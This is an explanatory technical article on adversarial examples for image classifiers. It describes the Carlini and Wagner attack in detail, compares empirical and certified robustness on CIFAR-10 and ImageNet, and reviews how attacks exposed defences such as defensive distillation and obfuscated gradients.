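# Adversarial Training with the Carlini and Wagner Attack, Compared with Certified Defences on Large Image Models

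## Adversarial examples and the two ways to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it, though a person still sees the same object. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, one of the best-known ways to produce such images, searches for the smallest change that makes a given network err. Researchers have used it as a standard test of defences since 2017.

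*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides defences against adversarial examples into empirical and certified ones. The most widely studied empirical defence is adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training images and the network learns from the perturbed copies. A certified defence provides a proof, for each image it covers, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's prediction.

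### Classifiers, logits and margins

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue channels, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

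How safely it gives the right answer depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest of the others. If Z(x) stands for the logits of image x and t for its correct class, then

margin(x) = Z(x)ₜ − max Z(x)ₖ, taken over all classes k other than t.

If a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 9.1 for "dog", 7.4 for "wolf" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.7. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong, so fooling it requires pushing the margin below zero. Many attacks minimise the margin directly, and some certificates bound how fast it can fall as the image changes.

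### What an attacker can do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly, and altered them until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

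Random noise does much less damage than adversarial perturbations. In the same work, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of simple networks on handwritten digits to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial robustness is therefore a worst-case property, and a network can do well on noisy images without having it.

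Finding the worst case requires knowledge of the network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume a white-box attacker, one with complete access to the architecture and all the parameters. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how the margin responds to a small change in each pixel value, and use it to reduce the margin step by step. They argue that this assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because someone who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original network.

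Ordinary networks fail quickly under such attacks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For the median image, the attack needed three steps to succeed. Each step was a quarter of the permitted change, so the attack had used at most three quarters of the limit by then.

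### Norms and radii

"Permitted change" needs a unit. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of n differences between the altered image and the original. Most work on images measures δ in one of two norms:

- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is its Euclidean length;
- the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the whole image or concentrate in a few pixels. The radius, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in the stated norm. Researchers tend to give L-infinity radii in 255ths, so a radius of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to four brightness steps.

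The usual radii are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took the thresholds for *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of defended networks, from earlier work, reasoning that changes this small should leave an image's true label intact. They concede that resistance to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm best matches human perception. The choice of norm matters because a network that withstands changes spread across the whole image may be much weaker against changes confined to a few pixels, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

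### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the literature uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet became the standard test of image recognition through an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents. The version in common use has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Networks usually take ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour channels, that makes 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10.

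ImageNet is harder to defend partly because many of its classes resemble one another. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) merged similar classes into broad groups and put 118 of them in the group "dog". A perturbation that changes the prediction from one breed to another counts as a full error, and the highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes often scores close to the correct one.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, because adversarial training has to attack the training images as it goes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used its merged classes partly because even an ordinary ImageNet classifier took a lot of computation to train. A year later, *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) estimated that adversarial training required hundreds of graphics processors for several days. Newer methods need less computation, but computing demands still affect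 how experiments are designed. For example, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack used in training from ten PGD steps to three for its ImageNet runs.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the scores of models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On average, the 98 CIFAR-10 models classified 87.49% of unaltered images correctly and 53.44% after an attack of L-infinity radius 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% after an attack of half that radius, 4/255.

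### An upper bound and a lower bound

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore compute upper or lower bounds instead.

From above, they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This is the empirical robust accuracy. Every image the attack breaks is certainly breakable, but a survivor may only have been lucky in its attacker, so the count can be too high and never too low. From below, they count the images that the network classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. This is the certified accuracy, and it errs the other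 way, since an image without a proof may be perfectly safe. Adding clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, gives an ordering that holds for any one network:

clean accuracy ≥ empirical robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy ≥ certified accuracy.

Clean accuracy is highest because the attacker can choose to leave the image unchanged. The ordering assumes that every measurement uses the same test images, norm and radius. If a certificate relies on random sampling, the last step in the ordering holds with a chosen statistical confidence, which is normally very high.

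Ten imagined test images show how the four figures come apart.

| Images | Unaltered | After the attack | Under every allowed change | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 4 and 5 | correct | correct | correct | no |
| 6 | correct | correct | an error exists | no |
| 7 and 8 | correct | wrong | an error exists | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
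| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

An experimenter can measure the 80, the 60 and the 30, but not the 50. A stronger attack might fool the model on image 6 and lower the 60 to 50, but no attack could lower it further. A tighter proof method might prove images 4 and 5 robust and raise the 30 to 50. Until one of these happens, nobody can tell which of images 4, 5 and 6 is vulnerable.

Every correctly classified image lies at some true distance from the nearest image that the network misclassifies. A minimum-norm attack such as CW searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the distance it returns is never below the true one. A certificate gives a radius that is never above the true distance. PGD is a fixed-radius attack. It searches for the most damaging perturbation within a given radius, so it tests whether the network can be fooled at that radius instead of measuring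 a distance.

The gap between the bounds varies a great deal. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, built with verification in mind, has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, an empirical robust accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. Lai and colleagues tested one of their certified CIFAR-10 networks, which has a clean accuracy of 81.1%. At an L2 radius of 36/255, its accuracy was 76.1% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy was 69.9%. At 108/255, the figures were 62.6% and 40.4%, a gap of 22 points. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from loose proofs and how much from failed attacks.

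A better attack can also lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images at L-infinity radius 4/255. The best network, a Swin-L, has 79.7% accuracy on clean images, 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack. A smaller ResNet-101 falls from 46.5% under PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack. A better attack can also change the order of a leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 entry with the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench, 75.28%, ranks second because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below a rival's 73.71%.

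Researchers disagree about which bound matters more. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their benchmark, arguing that they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification, and that attacks usually give a closer estimate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that an empirical figure holds only for a fixed set of attacks, whereas no attacker who stays within the radius can push accuracy below the certified figure. The first argument seems stronger for ranking many networks, but the second matters more to someone who has to rely on a single network against unknown attackers. Attacks remain useful even on certified networks because, as Doldo and colleagues observe, the software that produces the proofs can contain mistakes, and an attack that pushed accuracy below the certified figure would expose one.

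### Why results in different norms do not compare

The ordering breaks down when the figures use different norms, and the discrepancy is severe for large images. Suppose an attacker with an L-infinity radius of ε changes all n pixel values by the full amount. The perturbation then has an L2 length of √(nε²) = ε√n, the longest possible within the L-infinity limit. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every perturbation of L-infinity size up to r/√n, but at any larger size, some perturbations fall outside it.

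For a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. An L-infinity radius of 4/255 therefore allows L2 changes of up to 4/255 × 388, or about 6.1. An L2 certificate of radius 1 covers an L-infinity radius of only 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. Converting an L-infinity guarantee to L2 gives an even weaker result. An L2 change of size 1 can move a single pixel value from 0 to 1, so robustness at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 guarantees nothing against L2 changes larger than 4/255, or about 0.016.

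Image size also affects how large an L2 change an L∞ radius allows. On CIFAR-10, where √n is about 55, the usual radius of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.7. The usual ImageNet radius, 4/255, is half as large but allows L2 changes up to three and a half times as large.

This is why results in different norms can't be compared directly. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) reports a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. That is higher than the 62.3% that the Swin-L kept under AutoAttack, and it comes with a proof. But an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity radius of only about 0.33/255, roughly a twelfth of what the Swin-L faced.

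Lai and colleagues measured the robustness of a single CIFAR-10 network in both norms. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.0% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, even though that radius looks smaller.

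## How the Carlini and Wagner attack works

The CW attack turns the search for the nearest adversarial example into a minimisation problem that gradient descent can solve. Carlini and Wagner built versions for the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm, and the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. In *l2_attack.py*, his code for the L2 version, Carlini (2016) calls it the most efficient attack and recommends it as the primary test of a defence.

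### From a constraint to a penalty

Take an image x with correct class t, and suppose the attacker wants the network to output some other class, s. The ideal perturbation δ solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, provided that the classifier outputs s for x + δ and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent can't use the condition about the class. The classifier's output jumps from one class to another, so there is no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had got round this by adding the network's cross-entropy loss to the squared distance and trying different weights for the two. (Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class.) Carlini and Wagner kept that plan and looked for a better loss. They minimise

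‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a penalty that is zero or less only when the classifier outputs the target class, and c is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. The penalty they settled on is

f(x′) = max( max Z(x′)ₖ − Z(x′)ₛ , −κ ), with the inner maximum taken over all classes k other than s.

The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the dog photograph described earlier, with "wolf" as the target, the penalty starts at the margin of 1.7 and shrinks as the gap between the two logits narrows. If κ is zero, the penalty reaches zero when the logits are equal and stays there. After that, only the distance term acts, pulling the image back towards the original.

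The number κ (kappa) sets the confidence of the result. With κ = 2, the penalty keeps falling until "wolf" leads by 2. At κ = 0, the image ends up on the border between two classes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a further slight change may then undo the error. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances and a higher κ when they wanted images that would also fool a second network.

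An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can use the untargeted form:

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ₜ − max Z(x′)ₖ , −κ ), with the inner maximum taken over all classes k other than t.

This is the margin of the correct class, cut off at −κ. It is called the CW loss or the margin loss, and many later attacks use it without the rest of the CW method. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a widely used attack library, gives both the targeted and untargeted forms. Carlini and Wagner used only the targeted form in their experiments. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. The untargeted search follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may not have the nearest decision boundary.

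### A linear example

A model with two classes and a linear margin is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the margin at x is 1 and its gradient has length 5 everywhere. Moving a distance d in the steepest direction lowers the margin by 5d, so the nearest error lies at 1/5 = 0.2. Leave aside the limits on pixel values and set κ to zero. The best perturbation points in the steepest direction, so only its length matters, and the attack minimises

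d² + c · max(1 − 5d, 0).

When d is below 0.2, the slope of this sum is 2d − 5c, which is zero at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the search settles at d = 0.1. The margin there is still 0.5, so the attack fails, as it does for every c below 0.08.

When c is at least 0.08, the sum falls until d = 0.2, where the penalty reaches zero. Beyond that point only d² remains, so the sum rises. The minimum therefore stays at 0.2 whether c is 0.1 or 100. At exactly 0.2 the two classes tie, so a real attack selects an image slightly beyond it. Setting κ to 1 would move the minimum to 0.4 and raise the threshold for c to 0.16.

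This fits the description in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), which presents CW as a penalty method that works once the penalty's weight is large enough. That description also suggests skipping the search for a good c by making it very large, which would work in exact arithmetic on a linear model but can fail in practice because gradient descent moves in steps. With c = 100, the penalty's slope at the starting point is 500 and the distance term's slope is zero. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would move to d = 5 in its first step, 25 times the required distance, and then need about 160 steps to return to 0.2. In the linear model it does return to the right place, but in a real network the border curves, so a first step that doesn't account for distance can end up near the wrong part of it.

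### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner saw both kinds of failure when they ran the attack with values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations grew longer above 1.

Carlini and Wagner use the smallest c that produces an error. This doesn't always give the shortest perturbation. In 70% of cases, the perturbation was within 5% of the shortest found with any value of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

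Carlini's code finds this value by trial. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by ten until an attack succeeds. After that it bisects, trying the midpoint between the largest c that has failed and the smallest that has worked. By default it makes nine tries. On the linear example, they would go like this:

| Try | c | Distance reached | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | no |
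| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.138 | no |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 0.194 | no |
| 6 | 0.0888 | 0.2 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0831 | 0.2 | yes |
| 8 | 0.0803 | 0.2 | yes |
| 9 | 0.0789 | 0.197 | no |

The third try finds the answer here, and the other six only close in on the threshold of 0.08. On a real network the later tries can improve the result, because a smaller c often leads to a misclassified image closer to the original. The code checks the image after every step of every try and returns the closest misclassified one, so a poor last try does not worsen the result.

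The attack takes a lot of computation because each try can run for 10,000 steps, for a total of up to 90,000 gradient computations per image. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes penalty methods in general as slow in practice but easy to adapt to different distance measures. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) suggests fixing c to save time. This is risky because, as the MNIST experiment shows, the attack fails if c is too small, and the distances are inflated if it is too large.

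### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner chose their penalty by experiment. They tried seven candidates, each with three ways of keeping pixel values valid, and attacked 1,000 MNIST cases with every combination. Each attack tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps for each. The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks with randomly chosen targets, and the success rate in brackets.

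| Penalty | Change of variable | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2: gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
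| f5: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6: gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The logit gap, f6, became the CW loss, and its smoothed version did almost as well. The probability gap has a lower mean in the first column, but only because it failed on more than half the cases, presumably the harder ones. When the attacker had to reach the most difficult target class, the probability gap's success rate fell to 18%, while the logit gap still succeeded every time. The seven functions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

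Carlini and Wagner base their explanation on an experiment in which they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns a straight line into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability hardly changes at first and then rises steeply near the decision boundary. A penalty based on that probability therefore has a tiny gradient at the original image, and c must be huge for the search to start moving. The gradient then grows exponentially, so the same c soon makes the penalty outweigh the distance term, and the search becomes greedy. No single c suits both the start and the end of the search with this penalty, but one value works throughout with the logit gap because its slope stays roughly constant.

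For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. For f4, the average c that worked was a million.

The argument accounts well for the failures of f2, f3 and f4, which use probabilities directly. It is less convincing for cross-entropy, where the gradient depends on which class the loss refers to. In a two-class model with margin m, an attacker can try to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class. The slope of that loss with respect to the margin is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is one half at the border and about 2⁻²⁰ at a margin of 14, in line with the measured gradients. If the attacker instead lowers the cross-entropy of the target class, the slope is close to 1 at the original image and shrinks only after the target has taken the lead, so the attack does not start with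 a tiny gradient. The printed formulas for f1 and f5 both contain errors, and it isn't clear which version the experiment used. Carlini and Wagner also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although in their table it succeeded every time, at distances about a quarter longer than with the logit gap.

The attack needs access to the network's logits because its loss is computed from them. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, the page that accompanies the code, asks users to supply the network without its softmax layer. The program in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) stops with an error if the network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, since such outputs are likely to be probabilities rather than logits.

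Logits also give a usable gradient when a network assigns extremely high confidence to its answers. The probabilities can then be so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The attack defeated defensive distillation, a leading defence of the time, by using the logits instead.

### Keeping pixel values valid

Nothing so far stops the search from making a pixel blacker than black. The table's three columns are three ways to prevent it.

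Clipping after each step resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1. This is simple, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the momentum doesn't account for the change to the image. Clipping inside the loss avoids this problem by leaving the original value unchanged and feeding the network a clipped copy. But once a value is well past the limit, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped copy, so the gradient for that value is zero and can't guide it back into range.

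The change of variable avoids both. The attack gives every pixel value its own unbounded number w and sets

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. The optimiser is free to move w anywhere. With this substitution, the full L2 attack is to find the w that minimises

‖½ (tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½ (tanh(w) + 1)).

As a side effect, the substitution makes very dark and very bright pixels slow to change, because a pixel value changes with w at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′). This rate is 0.5 for a mid-grey value of 0.5, but only about 0.02 for a value of 0.99. A pure black or white value would need an infinite w, so programs first shrink the range very slightly. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) does this with a constant inside the tanh.

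With the logit gap as the penalty, clipping after each step gave a slightly better mean distance than the tanh change of variable, 3.41 compared with 3.47. Clipping inside the loss was worse, at 4.11. The main benefit of tanh is that any optimiser can run without special handling of the limits on pixel values.

### The optimiser, restarts and rounding

Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its recent gradients. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but took much longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps, so most of the 10,000 steps bring only small improvements.

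Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest one. To reduce this risk, the attack can start several times from random points near the original image. Carlini and Wagner draw these points from a ball around the image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, because any closer example must lie inside that ball. Carlini's code omits the random restarts and begins every attempt at the original image.

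The last step is rounding, because the search treats pixel values as continuous but an image file stores only whole brightness steps. Earlier researchers mostly ignored this difference, which was safe because their attacks changed pixels by many steps. The changes that CW finds can be smaller than a single step, so rounding may erase them. When rounding spoils an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole steps. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only images that still fooled the network after rounding.

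### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The other two norms don't suit gradient descent. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient, and the L0 attack works by eliminating pixels instead. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed to the error. It resets the pixel that contributed least, freezes it at its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the method returns the previous solution. The method can't shrink that solution's set of changed pixels any further, though a smaller set may exist.

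The attack uses both the gradient and the size of the change to choose which pixel to freeze. Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler method of choosing the pixel with the smallest change left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution, and Carlini's code freezes several pixels per round.

The L-infinity norm has a gradient, but a misleading one, because it depends only on the single largest change. Suppose one pixel value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. Gradient descent shrinks the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes no progress. The L-infinity attack therefore replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

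minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. It shrinks by a tenth whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, and the search continues from where it stopped. The search ends when the attack can no longer keep every change below τ. Reaching 0.006, a typical result on ImageNet, takes 49 reductions. For both norms, c starts very small and doubles after each failure.

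### The original results on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner published their ImageNet results at a security conference in 2017. They attacked Inception v3, a Google image network that takes 299-by-299-pixel images, using 1,000 images that it had classified correctly. All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image, for every kind of target. To estimate the easiest and hardest targets for each image, they attacked 100 randomly chosen wrong classes instead of all 999. They label the easiest case "untargeted".

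| Attack (measure) | Untargeted | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW (L2 distance) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (L2 distance) | 0.91 | – | – |
| CW (L-infinity distance) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Iterative gradient sign (L-infinity distance) | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| CW (pixels changed) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

DeepFool was the strongest earlier L2 attack, but it can't target a chosen class. It treats the network as linear, computes the nearest border, steps towards it, and repeats until the class changes. On the linear example above, it would reach 0.2 in one step, with no search over c. On Inception v3, which isn't linear, DeepFool's perturbations were nearly three times as long as CW's. One likely reason is that DeepFool stops at the first error, whereas CW keeps searching for closer ones. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the mean distances for the easiest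 target were 0.17 for CW and 0.85 for DeepFool.

These distances are very small. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values. An L2 distance of 0.32 spread evenly over all of them would change each by about a sixth of one brightness step, and rounding would erase the perturbation. The mean distance for random targets, 0.96, would change each value by less than half a step. The same calculation for random targets gives about 1.5 steps on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it agrees with Carlini and Wagner's observation that their attacks did better as the task became harder.

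CW's lead over earlier attacks was smaller for L-infinity. Iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD, matched CW on the easiest targets but did worse on the others, where it also failed on 1% to 2% of images. Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of at most 1/255. Their averages support this only for the easiest targets. On average, random targets needed changes of up to about 1.5/255, and the hardest targets up to about 2.5/255.

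The CW L0 attack could not be compared with the existing method on ImageNet, because that method considered pixels in pairs, which would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per step on images this large. For the easiest target, the CW attack changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels.

### One attack, several programs

Most researchers who report a CW result used a version of the attack from a software library, and these versions differ. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran the L2 attack from five libraries against the same CIFAR-10 networks. They scored each version by how close its distances came to the shortest found by any attack in the benchmark. A score of 100% means that the version matched the shortest distance for every image. The adversarially trained network in the table was also trained on extra synthetic images.

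| Library | Score, undefended network | Score, adversarially trained network | Success rate, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 72.9% |

The success rate counts errors at any distance, so a sound attack should reach about 100%. On the defended network, two of the five versions each failed on more than a quarter of the images, while another succeeded on nearly all of them. Relying on either of the weaker versions would therefore have made the network seem more robust than it was.

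Some of the causes are mundane. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox computed the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes through the network instead of one. *Torchattacks* presents c as a setting the user chooses and doesn't describe a search for it. Its version of the attack also stopped after about 200 of the 1,000 steps allowed on the undefended network.

The benchmark allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, or roughly 1,000 gradient steps. Carlini's code can use 90,000 steps, so the scores are for a shortened CW. Under this limit, no version of CW made the top five for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, though the best versions were only about three points behind the leader on the undefended network. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that now lead across norms.

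## What the attack shows about a defence, and what it misses

After defeating defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a new defence to check at least that it could resist the same attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that such tests had become standard by 2018, but shows that passing them can be very weak evidence that a defence works.

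### Defensive distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network at temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
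3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, also at temperature T.
4. Classify new images with the second network at temperature 1.

The designers reported that raising the temperature made attacks fail more often. On MNIST, their success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced this to the change of temperature in the last step. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Suppose a distilled network gives the dog photograph logits of 910 for "dog" and 740 for "wolf". At temperature 100, these act like ordinary logits of 9.1 and 7.4. At temperature 1, the gap of 170 gives "wolf" a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic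 rounds both this probability and its gradient to zero, so an attack that relies on the probabilities has no gradient to follow.

This explains why DeepFool and Szegedy and colleagues' original attack failed. The original attack worked again once Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T or replaced its loss with the logit gap. An earlier method that picks pixels one at a time failed for a different reason. One version used logits, but it gave every class equal weight. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15, although the second change hardly affects the probabilities. Distillation makes this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

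Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image in all three norms. An attack with no distance limit should succeed against any network, so the distances are better evidence than the success rate. For random targets on MNIST, the mean L2 distance was 1.76 for the undefended network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Still, an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than three brightness steps.

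Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as the designers had reported, but the mean distance found by the CW attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

### Transferring high-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner proposed a second test, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on an undefended network and checks whether they also fool the defended one. This test doesn't use the defended network's gradients.

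The test needs a high confidence setting κ, because the second network's decision boundary may lie slightly further out than the first's. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and raised κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate climbed steadily and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

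Adversarial examples that transfer from another network expose a defence that only blocks gradients. A failed transfer is weaker evidence, because the two networks may have different weak points.

High-confidence examples are also useful against detectors, which try to flag adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. It failed to detect high-confidence examples even though the attacker had ignored the detector when making them.

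### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead attacks, making the network look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits each paper had set.

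Thermometer encoding is a clear example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and otherwise flips a whole digit, so the encoding has no useful gradient. The designers built an attack that operated on the encoded values, and their network kept 50% accuracy against it at an L-infinity radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

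Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding, so its output was correct, but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient backwards. They call this method "backward pass differentiable approximation". Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and to 1% at about half the radius. Using the ramp in both directions worked far less well because the attack then targeted a different network.

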